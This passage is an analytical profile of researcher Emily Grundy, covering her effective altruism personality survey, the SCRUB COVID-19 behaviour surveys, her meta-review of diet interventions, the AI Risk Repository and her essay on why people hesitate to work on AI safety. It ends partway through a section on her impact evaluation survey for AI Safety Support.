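# Emily Grundy: from behavioural science surveys to AI risk research

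## Education, research posts and collaborators

Emily A. C. Grundy is an Australian researcher in behavioural science, the study of what people do and why, often with the aim of changing their behaviour. Her most prominent work is the AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks from AI that appeared in 2024, on which she is third author. Earlier she worked on surveys of how people behaved during the COVID-19 pandemic and led a review of ways to change how much meat, milk and eggs people consume. She is not the British demographer of the same name.

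Much of her work has ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. Its followers have put money and effort into causes as different as malaria nets, farm animals and AI safety. AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including technical research, policy and the study of public attitudes. This range of causes helps explain how a survey researcher could move from hand-washing to diets to AI while keeping most of the same colleagues.

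Little biographical information about Grundy is available. On the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, an online discussion site for the movement, she describes herself in one line as a researcher at Ready Research and at BehaviourWorks Australia, Monash University, and her profile lists no degrees or dates. The other details of her education and career come from email addresses, bylines, the affiliations on her papers and the staff pages of groups she worked with.

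### A personality survey at the University of Melbourne

Grundy's earliest known research appears to be a survey of the personalities of effective altruists, since she used a student email address for it. She advertised the survey on the forum from the University of Melbourne and listed Luke Smillie, an academic there, as the other contact. The student address is the only evidence about her education, and it does not show which degree she was taking or whether she finished it.

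The survey was part of a wider project on how personality relates to moral judgements and actions. It was meant to describe what effective altruists are like, so that later studies could test for an inclination towards the movement among people outside it. Grundy also gave a practical reason for the survey, which was that its findings could help the movement grow by identifying people who would probably agree with its ideas but had never come across them. This depended heavily on the later studies, because members' scores mean little until they are compared with other people's. Even then, a difference could arise because the trait drew people in or because they acquired it after joining.

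Respondents had to be at least 18, fluent in English and willing to call themselves effective altruists. The survey took about 20 minutes. The team promised the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for mosquito nets, AUD$5 for each completed survey.

Recruiting through a forum post does not give a representative sample, meaning one that matches the population on things like age, sex and region. A percentage from a representative sample is a fair estimate for the whole population. *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* (Noetel, Saeri and Graham, 2024) could estimate the views of Australians because its survey was nationally representative. The Melbourne survey reached forum readers with 20 minutes to spare. Its results could describe those readers well but miss members who give money quietly and never post.

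One participant thought that some of the questions suited particular countries and suggested adjusting the prompts to the respondent's location. Grundy replied that the team was already altering those questions. The change would have helped later respondents, but it also meant that early and late respondents may have seen different versions of the survey.

A participant called Jamie complained that some items referred to "persons", which Jamie took to mean humans, and some to "others", which Jamie took to include animals. The choice of reading changed some of Jamie's answers. Grundy agreed that the scales could be ambiguous and explained that she had kept the wording to match existing scales. That is a good reason, because scores from a reworded scale can't be compared with those from other studies. But the ambiguity matters more with effective altruists than with most groups. Many of them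 count animal suffering among the world's main problems, so they could read "others" more broadly than the general public does and score differently even if their personalities were no different.

Jamie also pointed out that a donation to one fixed charity might attract some kinds of effective altruist more than others, and proposed letting people choose. Grundy answered that the team had to pick one because of constraints including the ethics application. That left people who favour global health with a slightly stronger reason to take part than people who favour animals or AI. Jamie's last complaint was a misunderstanding. Jamie had read at the end of the survey that money would go to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households. Grundy wrote that the AUD$5 did go to the malaria charity, but that tasks inside the survey could involve donations to others. Her answer suggests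 that the team wanted to observe choices about giving as well as collect self-descriptions.

Two participants asked to see the survey results. Grundy expected to post a summary on the forum and offered to email it to any participant. No published results are known.

Grundy also took part in the movement she was studying. In other comments on the forum, she asked for examples to use in a talk she was giving on effective altruism, and said she made a habit of writing to people who had given her career advice to thank them and tell them where her views had changed.

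### Deakin University and BehaviourWorks Australia

In June 2020, the Monash Lens article *SCRUB project digs deep into people's COVID-related behaviours* introduced Grundy as "from Deakin University", in the Australian state of Victoria, without making clear whether she studied or worked there. It presented her as one of the four people behind SCRUB, the Survey of COVID-19 Responses to Understand Behaviour, which ran in repeated waves in 2020 and 2021.

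The other three later co-authored both the diet review and the AI Risk Repository with her. Alexander Saeri is a psychologist interested in health, technology and the environment. Peter Slattery, who has a doctorate in information systems from the University of New South Wales, was a research fellow at BehaviourWorks Australia when the pandemic began. Michael Noetel was then at the Australian Catholic University. He is now an associate professor of psychology who studies the risks of advanced AI, according to the University of Queensland's *Associate Professor Michael Noetel*.

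Grundy next worked for BehaviourWorks Australia, which described itself as a behaviour change research enterprise within Monash University's Sustainable Development Institute (BehaviourWorks Australia, 2019). It brings researchers together with governments and industry. The evidence that she worked there comes from the Rapid Effective Action Development Initiative (READI), a research group that she, Saeri, Slattery and Noetel all belonged to. In a summary of the diet review, READI wrote that the Victorian Government had been funding SCRUB for 16 months, mainly to pay Grundy and Saeri, as BehaviourWorks employees, to run the survey.

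When the summary was written, READI was still revising the full paper on the diet review for submission, and the journal *Future Foods* received that paper on 24 October 2021. The 16 months of funding must therefore have begun by June 2020, when, according to Monash Lens, Grundy was at Deakin. She may have held two positions for a while, or READI may have been counting from the start of the project's funding, with Grundy joining the payroll later.

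Grundy was still at Monash when *Interventions that influence animal-product consumption* (Grundy, Slattery and colleagues, 2022) came out. The paper lists her affiliations as BehaviourWorks and READI and gives a Monash email address for correspondence. Her only recorded title at Monash is "Researcher", which appears on her forum profile.

### READI and Ready Research

READI started as a side project for people with jobs elsewhere. In 2020, Monash Lens described it as a global group of researchers working together on significant societal issues. A little later, in READI's *What interventions influence animal-product consumption?*, Grundy, signing as project lead, wrote that its purpose was to do behaviour science research that improves decisions and behaviour on the world's most pressing problems.

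Meta-reviews were one of READI's main products. A systematic review gathers the studies on a question by search rules that another team could repeat. A meta-review gathers existing reviews in the same way, so it can cover a much broader field than anyone could by reading single studies, but gaps and errors in those reviews carry over into it. READI had completed a review of what promotes charitable donations before Grundy's review of diets. In 2021 it expected to turn next to how institutions could make better decisions, not to AI.

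The group changed its name soon after. Grundy's paper still used the name READI when *Future Foods* accepted it in December 2021. By 24 June 2022, when Slattery created a topic page for the group on the EA Forum, it was called Ready Research, according to the page's edit history. He described the group as volunteers who do behaviour science research. On 19 December 2022 he changed the description to say that Ready Research "provides research, training, and communication services". Over the same six months, the posts filed under the topic shifted from charity, teaching and diet towards AI governance and the AI safety community. An essay by Grundy on why people stay out of AI safety work was added later.

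Ready Research later had a consulting arm and an academic arm. It says the academic arm is at the University of Queensland, under Noetel, and lists among its aims helping people make important decisions, improving global health and reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster).

Sources credit others with founding Ready Research (READI). BehaviourWorks Australia says that Slattery's interest in moving knowledge into practice led him to set it up. Stackforce, a website of career profiles, lists Noetel as a co-founder from April 2019, which is weak evidence for the exact month but consistent with the group being active by mid-2020. Monash Lens comes closest to crediting Grundy. It says the four researchers founded SCRUB and are "also involved in" READI, which could easily be misread as saying they founded both.

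Only four of the 23 authors on the diet paper list READI as an affiliation: Grundy, Slattery, Saeri and a Michael Zorker, who is almost certainly Noetel, since READI's own list of contributors has Noetel in his place. So Grundy was an early and central member of READI, but the claim that she co-founded it has no support at present.

### MIT FutureTech and the Queensland question

Grundy's last known affiliation is MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that is directed by Neil Thompson and hosts the AI Risk Repository. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) lists her under both MIT FutureTech and Ready Research. The paper is, as its subtitle states, a meta-review, and it applies to published classifications of AI risk the method that the same people had used on charity and diets. Kun Zhao, a co-author of the diet paper, is also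 a collaborator on the repository.

The 2024 affiliations suggest that Grundy did not hold a post at the University of Queensland, even though Noetel runs the academic arm of Ready Research from there. Slattery and colleagues listed Ready Research and Queensland's School of Psychology as separate institutions. Noetel had both affiliations, Jess Graham had only Queensland, and Grundy, Saeri and Slattery had Ready Research and MIT FutureTech. Membership of Ready Research evidently did not bring a Queensland post. Ready Research also distinguished itself from the university when it described the Survey Assessing Risks from AI, a survey of Australian adults, as a collaboration between the two.

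Saeri has since gained a University of Queensland affiliation. The MIT AI Risk Repository's current staff list, *Team*, lists Saeri at both MIT FutureTech and Queensland, but Grundy only at MIT FutureTech. Grundy could conceivably have held a Queensland appointment at another time, but there is no evidence of one, and it would be wrong to describe her as a University of Queensland researcher.

She left MIT FutureTech sometime between the 2024 paper and 2026, when its *Team* page and the repository's own list both listed her under "Alumni". The repository's list describes her as "Co-author, AI Risk Repository", which doesn't specify whether MIT employed her, for how long, or whether she ever worked there in person.

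Grundy's current workplace is unknown. Her forum profile still lists Ready Research and BehaviourWorks but not MIT, so she probably wrote it before the repository, and it can't be relied on for her current position.

Her former colleagues still work together on the repository project, which Saeri directs. Slattery leads its engagement with outside groups and Noetel is its specialist in research methods. In June 2026 the University of Queensland (2026) announced a study by the three of them with Graham and Thompson, in which experts assessed the risk of AI catastrophes. The study used the Delphi method, collecting the experts' answers anonymously over three rounds. Grundy is not a co-author.

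## Pandemic surveys and a review of ways to change diets

SCRUB began in March 2020, when Australia was about to close its borders. Slattery had been working on an online pledge to wash hands and stay home. According to Monash Lens, he then turned from whether pledges could slow the virus to how social science could help governments understand what the public was doing. The team built on COSMO, a survey project of the World Health Organization's (WHO) European office. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Survey of COVID-19 Responses to Understand Behaviour (SCRUB)* (2020) describes SCRUB as a "living survey" that the researchers would keep running and revising throughout the pandemic.

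### How SCRUB worked

Each round, or wave, was an online questionnaire for adults that stayed open for five days to two weeks. For the core questions, people rated how often, from "never" to "always", they had done things such as washing their hands properly, keeping their distance and staying at home in the past seven days. Other questions covered worries, mental health and confidence in authorities.

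Between the first survey wave and the second, which closed on 4 May 2020, the WHO fell from the second most trusted authority to the least trusted, while Australian authorities stayed near the top. BehaviourWorks Australia's *Covid-19 SCRUB survey waves 1 and 2* advised policymakers to put the Department of Health's name on recommendations where they could, and to avoid using the WHO's unless they had no choice.

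The survey also asked people who took a precaution only sometimes, rarely or never to choose their reasons from a list drawn from behavioural theory, such as forgetting, not knowing how, lacking the resources or thinking that nobody else was doing it. Slattery, Buckland and colleagues reported in *Wave 3 SCRUB Covid-19 survey* that in mid-May, 45% of those who weren't reliably staying home chose "no one else is doing this", and only 9% lacked the resources. Among those who weren't reliably washing their hands, 35% said they forgot. The team therefore suggested telling the public that most people were staying home, and putting up stickers and signs about hand-washing. This advice is sensible, but people may pick the reason that sounds best, and removing it might not change what they do. The researchers had also planned to test interventions directly, which would have given better evidence,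 but Grundy's summaries of waves 4, 7 and 8 report no such tests.

The team repeated the survey because the rules, the case numbers and policymakers' questions kept changing. It rewrote much of the questionnaire between waves, so some questions were not asked throughout. The question about masks, for example, first appeared in wave 6, in late July 2020, so SCRUB has no comparable figures from the first outbreak.

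In most waves, most respondents were new, though some people answered more than once. By July 2020 the team was aiming for 1,000 people in Victoria and 700 in the rest of Australia in each wave, with the right mix of ages, genders and city and regional residents. That is too many Victorians for a national sample, so the public summaries probably used a rebalanced subset. The wave 8 summary covers 1,003 Australians in all, while a paper that used the same wave covers 994 Victorians alone.

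Recruitment was not random either. Isaac, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Associations of the Initial COVID-19 Lockdown on Self-Reported Happiness*, analysed 1,593 responses from May 2020. Some respondents came from a commercial-style survey panel and others from snowball sampling, in which people pass the survey on by email and social media. About 71% had a university degree or equivalent. Isaac and colleagues called the sample representative, but matching the population on age, gender and region does not correct for education, or for the absence of people who never fill in online surveys.

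### What Australians reported in 2020

Grundy was first author of the wave 4 summary, which covers 1 to 12 June, when the states were easing restrictions. In *SCRUB project wave 4*, Grundy, Slattery and colleagues reported that 82% of respondents kept up good hand hygiene and 90% kept their distance in public. People were less careful in private, with 21% keeping their distance from friends and family only sometimes, rarely or never. Among the 6% with cold or flu symptoms in the past week, 30% got tested and 47% went to work. The summary mentions more than 6,000 completed surveys from over 40 countries but doesn't give the number from Australia, so readers can't tell how precise these percentages are.

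By wave 7, from 6 to 12 August, Victoria was in a second and much larger outbreak. In *SCRUB COVID-19 Survey Wave 7*, Grundy, Mangiarulo and Slattery used 967 responses to dispute commentators' claims that lockdown fatigue and complacency were to blame. Compared with the month before, 65% of people said their compliance was unchanged and 28% said it had gone up, so at most 7% said it had gone down. Of those whose compliance had gone up, 42% gave the greater risk of infection as the main reason. Overall, 74% said they often or always followed the rules.

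This is decent evidence that compliance wasn't collapsing, but weaker evidence about fatigue, since tired people can still obey. Melbourne had also brought in a curfew and its strictest restrictions only days earlier, so some respondents may have been complying more simply because the law required more.

In late September, with cases falling, Slattery and Grundy found in *SCRUB findings Round 9* that 14.9% of 1,000 respondents said their compliance had dropped over the past month, while 14% said it had risen. Among those complying less, 38.5% said this was mainly because their area wasn't affected. The most plausible explanation is that people responded more to local risk than to the length of the restrictions.

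A University of Sydney study followed the same people over time, which SCRUB mostly did not. *Contextualising COVID-19 prevention behaviour over time in Australia* describes four surveys between April and July 2020, which recruited participants through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. According to the University of Sydney's *Australian study shows behaviour modification crucial to stop COVID-19* (2021), the main result was that people kept up simple hygiene but kept less physical distance over time. Most of that period was the lull between the two outbreaks, so this doesn't contradict wave 7, but it does show that "Australians are not becoming complacent" was true of particular months, not the whole year.

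Wave 7 found the same gap between public and private behaviour as wave 4. While 88% often or always kept their distance in public, at school or at work, 73% did so with family and friends at private gatherings. The most common explanation, given by 43% of the sample, was that friends and family were safe to have contact with. In her summary, Grundy recommended reminding people that relatives can carry the virus without symptoms.

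*SCRUB COVID-19 findings Round 8*, by Slattery and Grundy, covers 1,003 survey responses from 31 August to 4 September. In this wave, 81% said they often or always followed the rules. Worry about an overloaded health system had fallen from 51% to 44%. Among people with symptoms, 36% had spent time in a public place and 18% had gone to work.

### How far to trust the figures

With about 1,000 people in each wave, chance alone can produce a difference of roughly four percentage points between two waves. The rise in rule-following from 74% to 81% is larger than that. The fall in staying at home between the same two waves, from 74% to 71%, could be due to chance, although the wave 8 summary includes possible reasons for it.

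The testing figures are much less reliable. In wave 7, 15% of people with symptoms said they got tested, compared with 27% in wave 8, which Slattery and Grundy called a significant improvement. Neither summary gives the number of people with symptoms. If 6% of respondents still had symptoms, as in June, that was about 60 people in each wave, and the number tested rose from about nine to about 16. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. More people may have had symptoms in August, but the summaries should have included the numbers.

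*The introduction of a mandatory mask policy* (Scott, Saul and colleagues, 2021), whose 12 authors included Grundy and Saeri, offered a rough check on whether people answered the SCRUB survey truthfully. It compared their answers about masks with newspaper photographs of 304 people in public places in Melbourne. In the photographs, 43% of people wore masks before the government announced the mandate and 98% did once it was in force. In the survey, 44% of the Melbourne respondents on 20 July said they often or always wore one, and all of the Melbourne respondents on 26 July said "always".

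The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 18 people answered in the last three days of the survey. Larger samples of Victorians in the following weeks are more convincing, with about 93% saying they always wore a mask. The speed of the change also revealed a problem with the question. It asked about the past seven days, but on 26 July the mandate had been in force for less than a week. Scott and colleagues concluded that people were describing the day they answered. Other SCRUB questions used the same seven-day wording and may have had the same problem.

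Mask wearing is also an easy case for self-reports, since masks are visible and police were fining people for not wearing them. People may be less honest or less accurate about how close they sat to relatives at dinner.

### From the survey to the government

The Monash Sustainable Development Institute paid for wave 2, and the Victorian Government paid for the later waves. The team wrote a report for policymakers after each wave, including a detailed one on wave 3 for the Victorian Government, and put the results on a public dashboard with open data. The findings circulated throughout the Victorian Government, according to Monash University's *Survey of COVID-19 Responses to Understand Behaviour (SCRUB)*. RACGP's *Many symptomatic Australians not staying home or getting testing*, a news report from the Australian college for general practitioners, dates the public release of the wave 8 results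 to 29 September, more than three weeks after the survey closed.

It is hard to tell whether any of this changed a policy. The claims that it did come from the people who ran SCRUB. In *Insights to Action*, Mendoza Alcántara and Saeri (2024) later studied the same problem in a federal survey of public attitudes to the pandemic. They could not establish a clear link between that survey and any policy, and the team that ran it couldn't see how others were using its data. SCRUB may have done better because it had a closer relationship with its funder, but no comparable evaluation of it is known.

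Grundy's best-documented work on SCRUB was writing. In May 2020, Innovations for Poverty Action listed Saeri, Slattery and Noetel, but not Grundy, as SCRUB's researchers. A month later, Monash Lens counted her among the founders. BehaviourWorks Australia's *Survey of COVID-19 Responses to Understand Behaviour* names Saeri as leader of the Australian team, which also included Slattery, Noetel and Grundy. Grundy was listed last on the media team for wave 3, and was the lead writer for waves 4 and 7 and Slattery's co-author for waves 8 and 9. No source identifies who designed which questions or did which analysis.

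### The review of diet interventions

Grundy's role in the diet review is much better documented. She was its first author and led the project, and the paper credits her, Slattery, Saeri and Noetel with the same ten kinds of work, from designing the method to writing the first draft. She also settled disagreements when two people extracted different information from the same review.

Grundy and colleagues wanted to find out which interventions change how much meat, dairy and other animal products people eat, or intend to eat. They registered their plan in advance and searched five academic databases on 21 February 2020 for systematic reviews published since 1990. They also searched the websites of relevant organisations, followed citations forwards and backwards, and asked an advisory board what they had missed. After removing duplicates, they had 11,989 papers to screen.

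Two people independently read each title and abstract, and a paper advanced to full reading if either of them voted for it. That left 72 papers, of which 18 met the criteria. Twelve of these reviews covered attempts to reduce consumption, mainly of meat, and the other six covered attempts to increase dairy consumption. The team included those six because a method that sells more milk might be adapted to reduce milk consumption, or used to sell soy milk.

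The team planned to convert every result to a common scale and calculate average effects. It couldn't, because most of the 18 reviews rarely reported effect sizes and only two had pooled any effects. Instead, the team used vote counting by direction of effect. It counted each study the reviews cited once, even if several reviews cited it, and recorded only whether the people who received the intervention ate (or meant to eat) less than the comparison group, regardless of the size or statistical significance of the difference.

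Information about the environmental effects of meat did best, with 10 of 11 studies pointing towards lower consumption. To test whether this could be luck, the team supposed that the information did nothing, so that each study was equally likely to point either way, like a coin toss. Eleven tosses have 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible sequences. Eleven of those have exactly ten heads and one has eleven heads, so the chance of at least ten heads is 12/2,048. A result as lopsided in the other direction would have been just as surprising, so the test doubles this:

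p = 2 × 12/2,048 = 0.012

The observed share is 91%, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 62.3% to 98.4%. This interval uses Wilson's method, which suits small samples and can't go above 100%. For a share s of n studies, with z = 1.96, its limits are:

[s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The 91% is a share of studies, not the amount by which people cut their meat consumption or the share of people on whom the information worked. If ten studies had each found that people ate one gram less meat a week, and the eleventh had found that they ate a kilogram more, the count would still be 10 of 11 and the p-value would still be .012. A study of 50 people also counts as much as a study of 5,000.

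The counts for the main types of intervention were:

| Intervention | Studies favouring it | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information on environmental effects | 10 of 11 | 62.3–98.4% | .012 |
| Information on health effects | 8 of 10 | 49–94.3% | .11 |
| Several arguments together | 11 of 16 | 44.4–85.8% | .21 |
| Individual lifestyle counselling | 6 of 8 | 40.9–92.9% | .29 |
| Messages tailored to the person | 6 of 10 | 31.3–83.2% | .75 |
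| Social norms | 4 of 4 | 51–100% | .125 |
| Smaller meat portions | 4 of 4 | 51–100% | .125 |
| Information on animal welfare | 2 of 2 | 34.2–100% | .5 |
| Prices and financial incentives | 0 of 2 | 0–65.8% | .5 |

Fifteen of the paper's 20 tests of this kind had too few studies to reach the usual threshold of .05. Even when every study agrees, a test needs at least six, since five out of five gives p = .063. Of the five tests with enough studies, only the one for environmental information reached the threshold. Multiplying its p-value by five, a simple correction for running five tests, gives about .06. So environmental information isn't clearly better than smaller portions or social norms, which researchers had studied less.

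The coin-toss assumption is also generous, because if researchers tend to publish studies that worked and not the others, most published results will be favourable even when the intervention does nothing. Few of the 18 reviews checked for this. Another difficulty is that people may not act on their intentions. One of the reviews behind the environmental result, by Bianchi and colleagues, found that information reduced the amount of meat people intended to eat in virtual settings, but found no evidence that it changed what they actually ate.

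Free tastings reliably increased dairy consumption, while general nutrition education did not. Grundy and colleagues suggested that tastings might also work for plant-based foods, but labelled this speculation. They found only one study on making plant-based meals the default in restaurants, and its results were favourable.

The team openly acknowledged that its evidence was poor. It graded the 18 reviews with AMSTAR 2, a standard checklist for judging systematic reviews. Eleven had not assessed whether their studies were at risk of bias, and ten did not meet even the checklist's partial standard for a thorough search. Only one had registered its plan in adequate detail. Many of the underlying studies shared SCRUB's weakness of relying on self-reports, in this case of what people ate, and most took place in rich Western countries.

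### What later reviews found

*Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (Green, Smith and Mathur, 2025) estimated the size of the interventions' effects, which the vote count could not do. Maya Mathur had also been an author on Grundy's review. Unlike that review, the 2025 paper drew directly on the original studies, and it included only randomised trials that measured consumption at least a day after the intervention. It covered 41 studies, with 112 interventions and about 87,000 people.

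The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.12. If consumption follows a bell curve, about 53% of people who received an intervention would eat less than the average person who didn't, compared with 50% if the interventions had no effect. Interventions aimed only at red and processed meat had a larger average effect, 0.25 standard deviations, but people may have switched to chicken or fish.

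This is compatible with Grundy's result, because a small but real effect would lead most studies to favourable findings and still make little difference to how much meat people eat. But it weakens the case for calling many of the interventions "promising", as her paper did.

The newer figure also has problems. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published two on the paper. Jan (2025), in *Evaluation 2*, praised its open data and code but objected that the team had guessed at many effect sizes, left out small studies and not seriously assessed bias. The anonymous reviewer in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1* (2025) thought the statistics were strong but the search was weak, because the team had relied on Google Scholar and earlier reviews it knew. Grundy's team had searched for reviews much more systematically, but most of those it found lacked the numbers it needed.

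Other researchers have since tried to get round that problem by examining the individual studies inside existing reviews. A 2025 overview, *Comparing the impact and mechanistic pathways of micro-environmental interventions targeting healthier vs. more environmentally sustainable food options*, did this for 31 reviews of changes to shops, canteens and other places where people choose food. It took nine suitable studies from a 2018 review by Bianchi and colleagues, with one rated strong in quality, four medium and four low. In *Universal Truths about Reducing Meat Consumption?*, Kwasny, Marth and colleagues (2025) asked whether interventions work equally well in different parts of the world, a question that could not be answered from Grundy's mostly Western evidence.

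## Her turn to AI safety and her account of what keeps people out

Grundy's first known writing on AI safety is *Why people want to work on AI safety (but don't)*, an essay she posted on the EA Forum on 24 January 2023. She has also written there about behavioural science, setting priorities and careers, but this is her only post specifically about AI safety. When she posted it, ChatGPT had been public for less than two months, and her published research was still about the pandemic and diets.

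She began the essay with the "eugh" she felt at the idea of doing AI safety work, by which she mainly meant research projects. She accepted that the work was important and urgent, and she wished she wanted to do it. An introductory course helped her work out why she didn't. She wrote the essay for people with the same mixed feelings, and for those trying to recruit them.

The title doesn't quite fit Grundy's account, which was about people who think AI safety work matters but don't feel drawn to it. That is a different problem from wanting to work in the field and being unable to find a job. Most of the later evidence is about people who already felt drawn to the work.

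### What put her off

Grundy found a world with advanced AI hard to imagine. The introductions she had come across listed what AI could already do, argued that it would become extremely powerful and then explained how this could go wrong. She could repeat that AI might make policy one day, but had no idea how it would write a policy or how people would deal with it.

She separated three levels of understanding: what AI could do, what that would look like in practice, and how it would work technically. Much of what she had read covered the first and third but left out the concrete description in between. Without it, she struggled to think of other problems or solutions. She also thought that big risks are hard to feel even without this gap, and that this difficulty harms people's judgement and motivation.

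Her remedy was for speakers to spend an extra 30 seconds asking the audience to imagine typing "Get to net zero emissions by 2030" into a system and getting back a step-by-step plan. Fiction could do this too, but only for people willing to find and read it.

She also wanted introductions to connect the present to the future, because people learn new things by relating them to what they know. "In the future, your doctor could be an AI" is hard to believe by itself, so she broke it into steps:

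1. A clinic brings in a program that gives a diagnosis when the doctor types in the symptoms.
2. The program keeps improving until it is more accurate than the doctor.
3. Devices such as robotic arms get better and cheaper, and the program uses them to collect data from patients.
4. Over thousands of interactions, the program learns how to connect with patients.

AI has now reached the second step in simulated cases. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports a study in *Science* in which the company's MAI-DxO system got 83% of very hard cases right, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials.

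One commenter argued that a specific story can expose flaws in people's thinking that they might miss if they stayed abstract, which is a better reason for telling such stories than motivation. But a detailed story feels more likely as it gets longer, even though each added step makes it less likely. If each of the four steps had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have about a 41% chance (0.8⁴). Grundy partly anticipated this problem, noting in a footnote that her examples were a way into the subject, not predictions. Another commenter suggested being as specific as possible while saying where you are uncertain, which seems right.

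Her next difficulty was that she didn't program and couldn't tell how much that mattered. She suspected that many people rule themselves out because they don't have a computer science degree, which would lose the field some good candidates. She wanted speakers and course organisers to explain which work requires technical skills, which is just easier with them, and which only requires understanding an idea. For example, she could imagine knowing what stochastic gradient descent is (the procedure that adjusts an AI model little by little to reduce its errors) without being able to carry it out.

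Ideally, she would have had a list of careers sorted by how much technical skill they need. Writing regulations, developing technology, surveying public attitudes and building a community all need different amounts.

A commenter doubted that anyone could make the list yet, because AI safety had very few established careers, especially outside technical research and engineering. The commenter had compiled a small list of roles but struggled to find clear examples of people's careers in them. Job advertisements from that spring partly support the commenter's view. *Are there enough opportunities for AI safety specialists* (2023) counted 110 openings in AI safety and policy in May, with 72 in research or software engineering and 40 in operations, including some overlap. So there was work for people who didn't program, and somebody could have sorted the openings by skill. But a vacancy doesn't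 show how people usually get such a job or where it leads. Grundy's request for clearer information about skills was therefore realistic, but her list of career pathways was probably premature.

The last barrier was jargon. When she read about AI safety, the question she asked most often was whether she was "just dumb" or the text was badly explained. Key texts were long and academic, and the same few analogies kept coming up. One compared "inner alignment", the problem of whether an AI ends up with the goals its training was meant to give it, to evolution, which selected humans for having children but did not stop them from inventing contraception. She thought newcomers would either waste time rereading such material or give up.

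She asked for videos, diagrams, and plain-language summaries of all the key ideas, with several analogies for each. As an example, she put a dense paragraph on "value learning" and "value specification" next to a simple version. The simple version said that we need to be clear about what we want from AI, and that we can give it either rules or many examples to learn from.

Grundy's simple version is much easier to read, but it makes the problem sound like a matter of writing good instructions. A newcomer wouldn't guess from it that an AI can learn the wrong lesson from clear examples. Grundy accepted that simple summaries may lose nuance but thought they were still worth having as a first step.

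Grundy warned at the top of the essay that she was probably overlooking resources, and some of what she wanted already existed or was being built. Commenters recommended aisafety.info, a site meant to explain the subject to newcomers, and the curriculum of AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. Grundy agreed that the curriculum was useful and added that discussing it with others had helped her.

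### How well her account holds up

Grundy said the essay rested mainly on her own experience and a couple of conversations with other people learning about AI safety. Slattery, Noetel and Saeri gave her feedback on it. Unlike SCRUB, she didn't survey people about their reasons, so the essay can't show how common her barriers are or whether other barriers matter more.

A commenter called Yonatan named two other barriers. One was impostor syndrome. Yonatan wondered what there was to add when such smart people were already working on the problem. The other was personal fit, since Yonatan did not know how to research a vague topic well. Grundy replied that both were probably widespread, particularly in AI safety, and that she could empathise.

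Better explanations would do little for either. They might help someone who feels stupid because the texts are obscure, but not someone who understands the texts and still feels outclassed. A clear description of the work could also show people that it doesn't suit them, which is useful to know but doesn't bring them into the field.

A 2024 survey of people in Australia and New Zealand who worked in AI safety, or hoped to, is the closest thing to a test of her account. A local organiser first interviewed 35 people for about an hour each and drew up a list of 15 barriers. Then 37 people rated how much each barrier had affected them, from 0 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). Seventeen of them already worked in the field and 20 wanted to. These are the average ratings for the two highest barriers and for those closest to Grundy's worry about skills:

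| Barrier | Everyone | Governance and policy | Technical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few well-paid local jobs | 3.11 | 3.46 | 2.81 |
| Lack of mentorship | 3.03 | 2.62 | 3.30 |
| Unsure how much upskilling the job needs | 2.72 | 3.08 | 2.55 |
| Unsure where their skills are best applied | 2.36 | 2.46 | 2.25 |
| Unsure what paid jobs exist | 2.11 | 2.31 | 2.00 |
| Hard to find career advice | 1.75 | 1.77 | 1.65 |

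Confusion about skills ranked third of the 15 barriers, which is decent support for Grundy's account. People aiming for governance and policy rated it slightly higher than others did, as she would have expected, but that compares 13 people with 21, so the difference could easily be chance. The two barriers rated above it, jobs and mentors, are not among those she named.

The survey responses also support Yonatan's point about impostor syndrome. About 83% of respondents said they at least sometimes had negative emotions such as low confidence, self-doubt or fear of failure while pursuing an AI safety career. Two-thirds sometimes or often felt lonely or disconnected.

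The survey can't show whether jargon or a lack of concrete pictures keeps people out, because none of its 15 barriers was about either. It also reached only people who had got past the "eugh", not those who gave up after one baffling article, so it probably understates the barriers Grundy cared about. The organiser, who had no training in social science or statistics, warned that there would be errors.

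Interviews with newcomers fit her account better. For *Problems of people new to AI safety*, 14 people described trying to enter the field, and almost all found it hard to navigate. They complained that there were too many topics and people to follow and little arranged for beginners. Navigating it was especially hard for those from unusual backgrounds such as psychology, which is close to Grundy's own. But only two of the 14 had a financially stable job in AI safety, although many had applied for numerous positions.

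A more recent case supports Grundy's view that a concrete picture is valuable. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026), a freelance web designer, describes becoming concerned about AI in late 2025. She was gripped by a video about *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop over the following years, which is the sort of step-by-step story Grundy had asked for. Marais then ran into difficulties as a generalist, and a reader who had met many people on AI safety courses replied that the routes in for generalists were still unclear and poorly developed.

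Grundy's barriers seem most plausible as reasons why people never start, and the shortage of jobs and mentors as a reason why those who start get stuck. The person who counted vacancies in 2023 doubted that a lack of interested young professionals was the main problem. If that is right, better introductions alone would mostly produce more applicants for the same jobs. Clearer information about skills would still help, since it could keep people from training for months for work they can't get.

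### Evaluating AI Safety Support

Grundy took on a paid project in the field the same year, designing a survey to find out whether AI Safety Support's services did any good. The organisation offered career coaching, events, financial administration for projects and informal conversations to people interested in AI safety. She described the process that November in *Getting Started with Impact Evaluation Surveys* (Grundy, 2023), a guide for other organisations.

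The EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects that build up the effective altruism movement, paid for the work. Websites that copy the fund's data list the grant as $5,930 for 16 days' work, or about $370 a day, awarded in January 2023. The official list is EA Funds' *Grants Database*, which covers 1,591 grants from 2017 to 2025. The fund's reasons for this grant aren't known. After 2021, the fund stopped prioritising detailed reports on its grants because it was short of staff time, according to *June 2023* (Barnes and Zhang, 2023), its first such report since then. Grundy's grant was small compared with the 83 grants recommended in that report, which averaged about $25,000.

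She started with a workshop where she asked the organisation's staff what each service was meant to achieve and how, what evidence would convince them it was working, and what else they were unsure about. For career coaching, the theory might be that encouragement leads people to apply for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, so more people end up working on AI safety. But people might just need to hear which jobs to apply for, rather than need encouragement.

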